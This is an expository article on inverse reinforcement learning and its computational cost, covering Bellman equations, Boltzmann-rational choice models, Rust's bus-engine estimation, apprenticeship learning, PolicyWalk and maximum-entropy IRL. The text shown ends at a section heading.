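# The computational cost of inverse reinforcement learning and what its approximations give up

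## Decision problems, rewards and the inverse question

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. An observer sees the agent's actions and the situations in which it took them, and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). By then, economists had spent more than a decade estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they arrived at much the same mathematics.

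Engineers turned to IRL because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers recorded an expert flying a model helicopter, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the result to train a helicopter. People who want machines to learn human preferences from behaviour hope to do something similar on a larger scale, but the amount of computation required is a practical obstacle. The standard way to test a guess about someone's reward is to work out how a person with that reward would act, which is itself a planning problem. Everyday life has far more possible situations to plan for than a laboratory maze, and an assistant that needs an hour to infer what its user is trying to do will usually be too late to help.

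### A maze as a decision problem

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tests methods for guessing which gem an agent is after in a maze. The maze contains keys, locked doors and three gems, one red, one yellow and one blue. Each key opens only one door, so an agent that uses a key carelessly can lock itself out of the gem it wanted.

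A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem with five ingredients. The first is a set of states. A state records everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the agent's square, the keys it has picked up, the doors that are open and the gems it has taken. "Markov" means that, once the state is known, the route the agent took to reach it gives no further information about what happens next. A maze with 40 squares, three keys, three doors and three gems has up to 40 × 2³ × 2³ × 2³ = 20,480 states, and each additional door doubles that number. The mazes of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had about 100,000 states.

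The other four ingredients are the actions (move, pick up, unlock), the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the maze, taking a given action in a given state always has the same result, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the agent wants the red gem, the reward can be 1 for picking it up and 0 for everything else.

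A policy gives, for each state, the action the agent takes, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses randomly. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards. The discounted return is their sum with later rewards counting for less, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a gem worth 1 adds 0.39 to the return if the agent takes it with its tenth action, and 0.14 if the agent takes it with its twentieth.

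The quantity that matters most for inference is the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

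Suppose the agent holds the only key it can reach and stands between two doors, with the red gem behind the left one and the blue gem behind the right. Unlocking a door takes one action, stepping through takes another, and picking up the gem takes a third. For an agent that wants the red gem, unlocking the left door has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81. Unlocking the right door has a Q-value of 0, because it uses up the key and leaves the red gem permanently out of reach. The immediate reward for unlocking either door is 0, so the difference in Q-values comes entirely from later rewards, and computing it requires looking ahead.

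### Value iteration

The Bellman equation has Q on both sides, so solving it takes some work. The simplest method, value iteration, starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, uses it to compute the right-hand side for every state and action, and takes the result as the next guess. One pass over the whole table is called a sweep. In the maze, starting from zero, each sweep spreads value back from the gem by one action. After k sweeps, the value is right for every state from which the agent can take the gem within k actions, and still zero for the rest.

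Each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table by at least a factor of γ. If every entry is within ε of its true value, then so is the best Q-value in each next state, and so is any average of those best values over next states. The update multiplies this average by γ and adds the reward, which is the same for the true values, so the new error is at most γε. After k sweeps the error is therefore at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. This bound can be exact, as in the maze, where a state k + 1 actions from the gem has a true value of γᵏ but still has 0 in the table.

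The speed of this method depends heavily on how patient the agent is. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.90, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Another method, policy iteration, evaluates one policy exactly, switches to the best action in each state under those values, and repeats. It typically finishes in five to ten rounds whatever γ is, but each round requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state.

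Computing optimal values or an optimal policy from a known reward is the forward problem, or "solving the MDP".

### Actions without the reward

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities, but not the reward. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. Ng and Russell assume the observed behaviour is optimal and characterise all the rewards that would make it optimal. There is always more than one such reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and other rewards usually fit too.

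Assuming strict optimality also makes inference from behaviour brittle. If an agent that wants the red gem unlocks the wrong door once, an observer who assumes perfect choice must permanently rule out the red gem as its goal. The reward function does not specify how often the agent makes mistakes, so the observer has to add an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, and the inference depends on that assumption.

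The usual assumption dates, in this setting, from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its Q-value. Writing Q with a subscript r for the Q-values under reward r,

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q_r(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\alpha\, Q_r(s,b))}$$

An agent of this kind is called Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics with the same form. The number α measures how reliably it picks the best action. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect choice. The more reward a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. In the two-door example, an agent that wants red and can only unlock one door or the other chooses the left door with probability 0.69 when α = 1 and 0.98 when α = 5. A value of α is meaningful only relative to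 the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving α leaves the behaviour unchanged. The model remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adopts it as the standard description of an expert's choices.

For a sequence of actions the observer multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid r) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q_r(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\, Q_r(s_t,b))}$$

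This is the likelihood of the actions under reward r. The full probability of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, but when the observer knows them, they are the same for every reward and cancel when rewards are compared, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Multiplying the action probabilities is valid only if the agent follows one fixed policy. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and a second one, that the agent is trying to earn reward rather than exploring. The formula fits less well when an agent learns as it acts, or commits to a plan and carries it out without reconsidering.

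### The soft Bellman equation

There is something slightly odd about the model so far. The Q-values in it describe an agent that will act perfectly from the next step on, while the formula has the same agent erring at every step. Much of the later literature uses a version in which the variation enters the planning as well. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth substitute, the log-sum-exp:

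$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s',a'))$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, and its solutions are called soft Q-values. Action probabilities are still proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is now the soft Q-value. The log-sum-exp is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most log(number of actions)/α, so the difference between the two equations vanishes as α grows. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the soft update also shrinks errors by a factor of γ per sweep, so value iteration also solves the soft equation.

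Economists reach the same equation by assuming the agent always takes its best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), averaging over them turns the maximum into a log-sum-exp, and the choice frequencies follow the Boltzmann formula.

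Machine-learning researchers more often derive it from an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, and Kang shows that no amount of data on states and actions could tell the two stories apart. As a picture of a person the bonus takes some swallowing. Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. It can also be large. With four actions and α = 1 it reaches log 4, about 1.39, in a single step, which is more than the gem is worth. So a given reward and a given α can produce quite different behaviour under the ordinary and the soft equation, and it matters which one an observer has used. (Economists also tend to write β for the discount factor γ, and σ for 1/α.)

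### Bayes' rule over rewards

With a likelihood in hand, the observer can treat the unknown reward like any other unknown quantity. Write D for the observed states and actions. The observer starts with a prior P(r), which says how plausible each reward seemed beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the plausibility of each reward after seeing the behaviour:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\, P(r)$$

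In the two-door example, with red and blue equally likely at first and α = 1, the agent unlocks the left door. An agent that wants red does this with probability 0.69 and one that wants blue with probability 0.31, so the posterior for red is 0.69. The agent can then step through the door or step back, and it steps through. For a red-seeker, the Q-values of these actions are 0.9 and 0.73, so it steps through with probability 0.54. A blue-seeker can no longer reach its gem, so all its Q-values are 0 and it takes either step with probability 0.5. The posterior for red therefore rises only to 0.71. Nearly all the evidence came from the choice of door, which was the only choice the agent could not undo. With α = 5, the same two actions raise the posterior to 0.99, so the observer's confidence depends as much on how reliable the agent is assumed to be as on what the agent did.

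The procedure is easy to carry out when there are only a few candidate rewards. With three gems, there are three candidates, each worth 1 for one gem and 0 otherwise. The observer solves the MDP three times and stores the action probabilities, then only has to look them up and multiply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set up their comparison method this way, with a uniform prior over the gems, γ = 0.9 and α = 1 unless they stated otherwise. The weakness of such a list is that if the agent wants something that is not on it, the posterior will still concentrate on something that is.

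The alternative is to let the reward be any set of numbers. With one number per state, the 20,480-state maze has a 20,480-dimensional space of candidate rewards, and the inference depends much more on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. A uniform prior between two limits suits an observer who knows nothing about the reward. A Laplacian prior, sharply peaked at zero, suits problems in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few valuable goal states. Many researchers instead shrink the space by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features, as in the helicopter work, so only the weights are unknown.

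An observer who has to act while uncertain about the reward can often use the posterior mean reward. The expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected return over the whole posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir prove.

Finding that average is harder because the space of rewards is continuous, so the posterior's normalising constant is an integral over every possible reward. Sampling methods avoid this integral because they move from one reward to another using only the ratio of the posterior at the two points. But that ratio depends on the likelihood of the behaviour under each reward, and the likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, so the sampler must solve a new MDP for every new reward it considers.

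## How standard methods plan inside a loop

The sampler at the end of the last section uses a nested loop. An outer procedure picks a candidate reward, an inner procedure solves the forward problem for it, and the outer procedure uses the solution to pick the next candidate. The classic methods all have this structure, but they differ a good deal in how many candidates they try and how much work they reuse from one to the next.

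### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A worn engine costs more to run and may fail on the road, while a replacement costs several thousand dollars. Rust wanted to use ten years of odometer readings and maintenance records to estimate the costs as Zurcher saw them, including the loss of customer goodwill after a breakdown.

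The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. In interval x, keeping the engine has reward −c(x), where c is the running cost over and above that of a new engine, and replacing it has reward −RC. Zurcher also knew things that the records leave out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running badly, or that the workshop was full. If these act as independent Gumbel shocks, the result is the soft Bellman equation with two actions and α = 1:

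$$Q(x,i) = u(x,i) + \gamma \sum_{y} p(y \mid x,i)\, \log\left(e^{Q(y,\text{keep})} + e^{Q(y,\text{replace})}\right)$$

Here u(x, i) is the reward for action i and y is next month's mileage interval. In one of Rust's preferred versions the running cost is a straight line, c(x) = 0.001θx, so the unknown reward comes down to two numbers, RC and θ. The estimation goes as follows:

1. Estimate from the odometer readings how far a bus travels in a month. This gives the transition probabilities and needs no planning.
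2. Guess RC and θ.
3. Solve the equation above for Q in every mileage interval.
4. Convert the Q-values into probabilities of keeping and replacing, and multiply them over the 8,156 monthly decisions in the data to get the likelihood.
5. Move RC and θ in a direction that raises the likelihood, and return to step 3 until it stops rising.

A final round starts from these values and re-estimates everything together. Rust called the method the nested fixed-point algorithm. The solution of a Bellman equation is a fixed point, meaning a table of values that another sweep leaves unchanged. Step 3 computes one inside every pass of the outer search.

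The estimates show why step 3 matters. Rust found RC ≈ 9.76 and θ ≈ 2.63, in units set by the size of the shocks. These values imply that at 200,000 miles, roughly where Zurcher tended to replace engines, the extra running cost is about 0.11 a month, or one per cent of the cost of replacement. One month's saving would not justify a new engine, so the decision makes sense only as an investment over years. Rust also fitted a version with γ = 0, in which Zurcher ignores the future. To explain the same replacements in that version, running costs have to rise 27 times as steeply, and the fit to the data is somewhat worse. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) reprocessed the raw data and found two types of error in the original analysis.

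Rust set γ at 0.9999 per month, a value at which plain value iteration needs about 46,000 sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold. Rust instead used Newton's method, which replaces the equation with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting system of 90 linear equations, and repeats. Two such steps gave a solution accurate to sixteen decimal places. They took 60 seconds on an IBM PC, and computing the likelihood and its derivatives from about 16,000 monthly records took another 180, so planning took only a quarter of the computing time in the best-known example of a nested loop. The Newton steps also give the derivatives of the Q-values with respect to RC and θ with little extra computation, so the direction for the outer search can be computed without solving any more MDPs.

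In *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) reran the bus problem on simulated data with 175 mileage intervals. Each estimate took 12 to 14 solves, one for each time the outer search evaluated the likelihood. The search took only about ten steps, but it sometimes tried a step and had to shorten it, which required another evaluation. With γ near 1, a solve took about a dozen ordinary sweeps to get close to the answer and then about four Newton steps. The whole estimation took less than a tenth of a second.

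The speed of the nested algorithm depends heavily on the method used in its inner loop. Su and Judd reported in 2012 that the algorithm was slow, but their version used only ordinary sweeps, and at γ = 0.995 it needed nearly 750,000 of them per estimate. They proposed removing the inner loop and giving the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser, with the Q-values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a set of constraints. Iskhakov and colleagues found this about as fast on small samples as the nested algorithm with Newton steps, but up to ten times slower on samples of around a million observations. The constrained version avoids solving the Bellman equation repeatedly, but it still has to plan, because its final solution must satisfy the equation in every state.

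### Apprenticeship learning

Zurcher's problem has two unknown numbers and one dimension of state. Robotics researchers wanted to learn from demonstrations of richer tasks, such as driving, and often cared more about reproducing the behaviour than about recovering the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the weighted-sum form of reward, r(s) = w · φ(s), with k known features φ and unknown weights w. In a driving task, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something.

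The method rests on a simple piece of algebra. For any policy π, define its feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The expected return of π is then w · μ(π). If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's too, for every weight vector of length at most 1. A learner that matches the features therefore does about as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wanted. The algorithm has six steps:

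1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP with these weights as the reward, to get a new optimal policy.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is the forward problem, and the algorithm solves it once for every new guess at the reward. Suppose the maze from the last section has one feature per gem, and the episode ends when the agent picks up a gem. An expert takes the red gem with its tenth action, so its feature expectations are 0.39 for red and 0 for yellow and blue. Suppose a random policy gets 0.05 for each. In a simpler variant of step 2, which Abbeel and Ng also give, the first guess at the weights is the expert's feature expectations minus the random policy's, or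 0.34 for red and −0.05 for each of the others. The optimal policy for those weights goes straight to the red gem, so its features match the expert's and the algorithm stops after solving the forward problem once. Its final weights imply that the expert dislikes yellow and blue gems, though there is no evidence of this in the demonstration. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm may never find the expert's reward.

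They also prove that the number of iterations is at most of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

The bound on iterations does not depend on the number of states, so a larger world makes each MDP slower to solve but does not necessarily require more solves. The bound is very loose. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid (16,384 states) with 64 features and γ = 0.99, solving each MDP exactly by value iteration. With features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound in their proof allows more than eight million iterations, while their convergence plot for this grid covers 30. They also ran 30 iterations in a driving simulator, using a discretised version of the road to solve each MDP. Two minutes of demonstration were enough to imitate each of five driving styles.

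### PolicyWalk

A Bayesian observer wants the whole posterior over rewards, which takes many more candidates. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with an algorithm they call PolicyWalk. It treats a reward as a list of N numbers, one for each state, places a grid with spacing δ over the space of such lists, and wanders from one grid point to the next. At every moment it holds a current reward R and a policy π that is optimal for R. Each step goes like this:

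1. Propose a neighbouring reward R′ on the grid.
2. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R′.
3. Check whether, in any state, some other action now has a higher Q-value than the one π picks.
4. If so, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration under R′, starting from π, to find a policy that is.
5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.

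After enough steps, the sampler visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability, and the average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

The check in step 3 is exact because a policy is optimal if and only if no single change of action improves on it in any state. So when the old policy passes, its Q-values under R′ are the optimal ones and the likelihood is correct. In the two-door example, an agent with one key should open the left door as long as red is worth at least as much as blue. A sampler that starts with red worth 1 and blue worth 0, and changes one of them by 0.1 at a time, doesn't have to plan until the best door changes, which can take several steps.

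Evaluating the old policy also takes work, but much of it carries over. For a fixed policy with transition matrix T, the values of all states are

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T)^{-1} R$$

which is linear in R. If the proposal raises the reward of one state by δ, the values change by δ times one column of the inverse matrix. A program that stores the inverse can therefore update all N values with N multiplications. Without that trick, step 2 requires a new linear system each time, which costs as much as a full round of policy iteration, and replanning takes only a few rounds anyway, so the saving would be modest. Storing the inverse has its own price. It has N² entries, or about 420 million for the 20,480-state maze, and the program has to revise it whenever the policy changes.

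When the policy changes, Ramachandran and Amir expect the new one to differ only slightly from the old, so that a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it. They do not report how often the policy changes or how many rounds are needed. The sampler also replans before it decides whether to accept a proposed reward, so some of the planning is done for rewards it then rejects.

The total computation also depends on how many steps the sampler takes. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the sampler gets close to the posterior in order N² log(1/ε) steps, provided the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy, so they argue that this condition is harmless, but the condition also affects the likelihood, which depends on α times the Q-values. If rewards shrink by a factor of N and α stays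 fixed, the model describes an agent that chooses almost at random. If α grows by a factor of N to compensate, the bound in their proof becomes exponential in N. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling mainly when the agent's actions carry little information about its reward. The sampler may still do well in practice. In their experiments on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm.

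### Maximum-entropy IRL

A gradient offers a more direct route through the space of rewards than a random walk does. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used one to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Like Abbeel and Ng, they use a reward that is linear in known features, with weights θ. They then assume that the probability of a whole path rises exponentially with its total reward:

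$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here f counts the features along the path, such as miles of motorway or hard left turns, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Of the distributions over paths that match the drivers' average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is as close to uniform as those counts allow.

The maximum-entropy model differs from the Boltzmann model with ordinary Q-values, as a small map shows. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off immediately, and the other two share a first road and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. An agent that compares optimal Q-values rates the two first roads equally and takes each half the time, so it follows the separate route with probability one half and each of the others with probability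 one quarter. Soft Q-values remove this discrepancy because the log-sum-exp gives the shared road extra value for having two good continuations.

To fit the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the observed paths. The log-probability of a path is θ · f minus log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count under the model. The gradient is therefore the drivers' average feature counts minus the model's. If drivers cover fewer miles of local road than the model predicts, the weight on local road goes down. No one can list every path through a city, so each gradient step computes the model's counts in two passes:

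1. The backward pass starts at the destination and works outwards. For each road segment s it computes Z(s), the sum over all onward paths of exp(total reward), by adding up exp(r(s)) Z(s′) over the segments s′ that can come next.
2. The share that each next segment contributes to Z(s) is the probability that the driver turns onto it.
3. The forward pass starts with all the probability at the origin, moves it along the roads according to those probabilities, and adds up the expected number of visits to each segment.
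4. Multiplying the visits by the features of each segment gives the predicted counts, and subtracting these from the observed counts gives the gradient.

When actions have deterministic outcomes, the backward pass is equivalent to soft value iteration. Taking logarithms and writing V(s) for log Z(s) gives V(s) = r(s) + log Σ exp V(s′), the soft Bellman equation with α = 1 and γ = 1. The likelihood also has a single peak in this case, so following the gradient leads to the best weights from any starting point. When outcomes are random, the equivalence is not exact, because Ziebart and colleagues average over outcomes inside the logarithm. They justify this approximation by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour.

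The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, and Ziebart and colleagues believed it was the largest IRL problem anyone had attempted. An exact gradient step can take more than the one solve usually described, because each destination defines a different MDP and needs its own backward pass. With about 1,850 training trips, each step could need up to 1,850 backward passes. To save time, they replaced the set of all possible paths with a smaller fixed set of reasonably good ones. The fitted model therefore gives zero probability to any route outside that set, even if many drivers take it. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

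### Inferring a goal from a list

Once the weights are known, the same quantities can reveal where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi has travelled from A to B, and write Z_d for the result of the backward pass from destination d. Ziebart and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(d \mid \text{route so far}) \propto \frac{Z_d(B)}{Z_d(A)}\, P(d)$$

The ratio is high when the trip so far has brought the taxi closer to d, and low when the trip has been a detour. One backward pass per destination gives Z_d for every segment in the city, so the observer can update the estimate at each junction with a lookup. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with five destinations.

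Psychologists developed the same kind of computation as a theory of how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, pausing at various points to ask which goal the dot was heading for. For each goal, their model plans the shortest route from every square. It assumes that the dot follows these plans with Boltzmann noise, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. Each maze needs three plans, each covering at most 153 squares.

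People's answers followed the model closely, but the best-fitting version depended on the task. A version that let the dot change goals fitted best when people judged its goal, while one that let it visit a subgoal on the way fitted best when they predicted its future moves. Changing goals requires no extra planning, because the observer already has a plan for each goal. Only the Bayesian update changes, shifting a little probability from each goal to the others after every move. A subgoal, however, could be any square in the maze, so the observer needs a plan for reaching every square, up to 153 plans instead of three. These are still trivial to compute in a maze this small, and they are enough to score every combination of subgoal and final goal.

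### Three ways of counting solves

"One solve per candidate reward" can mean very different amounts of work, depending on where the candidates come from.

An observer with a list of possible goals must solve one planning problem per goal. It can solve them all before the agent moves, and watching the agent for longer doesn't add any. Each new maze requires solving them all again, and the list can be long. If the agent may want one or more of ten objects, in any combination, there are 1,023 possible goals.

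A gradient method must solve the planning problem each time it evaluates the likelihood. In the bus problem, it did this slightly more often than it took a step. When the unknown reward has only a few parameters, the method usually needs tens of solves. The observer gets one best-fitting reward, with little indication of which other rewards would have fitted nearly as well.

A sampler may have to solve the planning problem for every reward it proposes, and it may propose hundreds of thousands. If solving the 20,480-state maze took one second, planning for each gem in a list of three would take three seconds, and a gradient search with 30 evaluations would take 30 seconds. A sampler that replanned at each of 100,000 proposals would take about 28 hours. How much of that time PolicyWalk's check saves depends on how often the optimal policy changes during sampling.

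When a problem requires repeated planning for more than one reason, the counts multiply. Learning the taxi drivers' preferences from trips to 1,850 destinations, using all possible paths, takes one backward pass per destination in every gradient step. Twenty steps would take 37,000 passes over a network of 300,000 road segments.

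## The intractability argument, premise by premise

Repeated planning is the usual reason for thinking that standard IRL only works on small problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most IRL methods require too much computation to use while an agent is acting in a complex domain, because they solve the MDP "for every posited goal or reward function, and for all possible initial states". They call computing an optimal plan for every goal in advance "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems.

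They cite two earlier works for this. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, judge the original Bayesian method unusable "for even moderate problem sizes". Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), gives the details. Its test problem is a 15 by 15 grid of 225 states, divided into rooms. The PolicyWalk sampler took about 600 steps to settle on this problem, and Michini's implementation solved the MDP at every step.

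The other work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), is about learning to play Atari games from demonstrations, with screen images as input. Brown and Niekum estimate that a single sample from the posterior would take more than ten hours, because the observer would have to train a game-playing program from scratch on each candidate reward.

The argument has four premises:

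1. Scoring behaviour under a candidate reward requires optimal values.
2. Every candidate reward needs its own solve.
3. Each solve has to cover every state the agent might start from.
4. Each solve is expensive.

### Testing a reward when the whole policy is known

If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer needs optimal values because the formula for the agent's choices contains them. But an observer can test a reward without any planning if the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, meaning the action the agent would take in every state. Ng and Russell study this important case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

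Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector R with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that whatever the agent does in a state is called a₁ there. If the agent goes left in one state and up in another, a₁ means "left" in one and "up" in the other. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state. The derivation, which Oh sets out in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is short:

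1. An agent that always takes a₁ has values V = R + γP_{a₁}V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R.
2. The policy is optimal if and only if no single change of action improves on it in any state. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so only the next states matter, and the condition is P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV in every entry, for every other action a.
3. Substituting for V gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1$$

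Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives the long-run value of each state under the agent's policy. Multiplying by P_{a₁} − P_a then compares the values of the states that a₁ and a lead to. Each row is a linear inequality for one state, and it holds if a₁ is at least as good as a in that state.

Suppose an agent can choose at every step whether to be in room A or room B next, and it always chooses B. The rooms give rewards R_A and R_B per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in B for ever is worth 10R_B, and starting in A and then moving to B is worth R_A + 9R_B. Always choosing B is therefore optimal exactly when 10R_B ≥ R_A + 9R_B, which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A. Deriving this condition required no search over policies.

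The forward problem is hard because the planner does not know in advance which action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. In the inverse problem, the agent has already done the planning and the observed policy shows which action it chose, so the observer only has to check that choice.

The inequalities also describe every reward that fits. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) analyse their geometry in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each inequality keeps the rewards on one side of a plane through the origin, so the rewards that satisfy all of them form a cone with its tip at zero. Zero always satisfies them. Depending on the problem, the cone may contain nothing else, it may contain non-zero rewards that make the policy optimal only in a tie with some other action, or it may contain infinitely many rewards that make the observed policy strictly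 better than every alternative. In the tied case, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can leave no non-zero reward that fits.

To pick one reward from the cone, Ng and Russell use a linear program, which maximises a linear objective subject to linear constraints. The objective is the gap in value between a₁ and the next-best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, and a cap on each reward stops the gaps from growing without limit.

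The program avoids planning, but it has n(k − 1) inequalities for n states and k actions, or about 100,000 for the 20,480-state maze with six actions (four moves, picking up and unlocking). In the form above, the inequalities also require an inverse matrix as large as the one in PolicyWalk. The program can avoid storing this matrix by solving for the values V and then computing the reward as R = V − γP_{a₁}V. Each inequality then compares just two values in a maze where each action has only one possible outcome.

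The main limitation is the input, because a recording of 20 actions shows what the agent does in at most 20 of the maze's 20,480 states. Ng and Russell give a separate algorithm for recorded trajectories, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes. The observer keeps a list of policies and repeatedly finds reward weights under which the expert does better than all of them, computes an optimal policy for the new reward, and adds it to the list. Each round therefore requires planning again. As with any method that assumes perfect choice, a single mistake by the agent also makes the inequalities rule out its true reward.

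One intermediate case is the method in Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which approximates the reward near the demonstration. It requires only that the demonstration be better than small variations on it, so the observer does not have to find the best plan overall. The premise still holds, though, for an observer who has a short, imperfect record and wants to use the Boltzmann model.

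### A solve for every candidate

Arora and Doshi find that many IRL methods share the nested loop described in the last section. They compare methods by how much computation one round takes, because the number of rounds varies so much between methods. Michini notes that the number of rounds has no fixed upper limit in general.

The observer largely decides, however, how many candidate rewards to try. A gradient method follows a single path through the space of rewards, so it may solve the MDP 30 times where a sampler solves it 10,000 times. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) avoids the sequence of solves altogether by turning the task of matching an expert into one linear program, whose unknowns are how often the learner takes each action in each state. The paper reports that this is up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. The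 program produces a policy rather than a posterior over rewards, and it has at least as many unknowns as a table of Q-values has entries, so a larger state space slows it down too.

Even a sampler can warm-start each solve from the previous solution. If it changes one state's reward by a tenth of the reward range, no Q-value can change by more than a tenth of the largest possible Q-value. With γ = 0.9, value iteration needs 66 sweeps to cut the worst possible starting error a thousandfold. Starting from the previous solution, it can reach the same accuracy by cutting the error a hundredfold, which takes 44 sweeps. That saves a third of the work but does not change the scale of the problem. Warm starts are less dependable when the planner is a neural network. Brown and Niekum point out that reusing what a network learned under one reward is not guaranteed to speed up training on the next.

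There can be too many candidate goals for an observer to list. Suppose the world has ten features with two states each, such as doors and lights, and that for each feature a goal may require one state, require the other, or ignore the feature. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such goals, and with 30 features there are about 200 trillion. A gradient method or a sampler can search the same space without visiting every goal, though a sampler may need a great many steps to explore it properly.

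### All possible starting states

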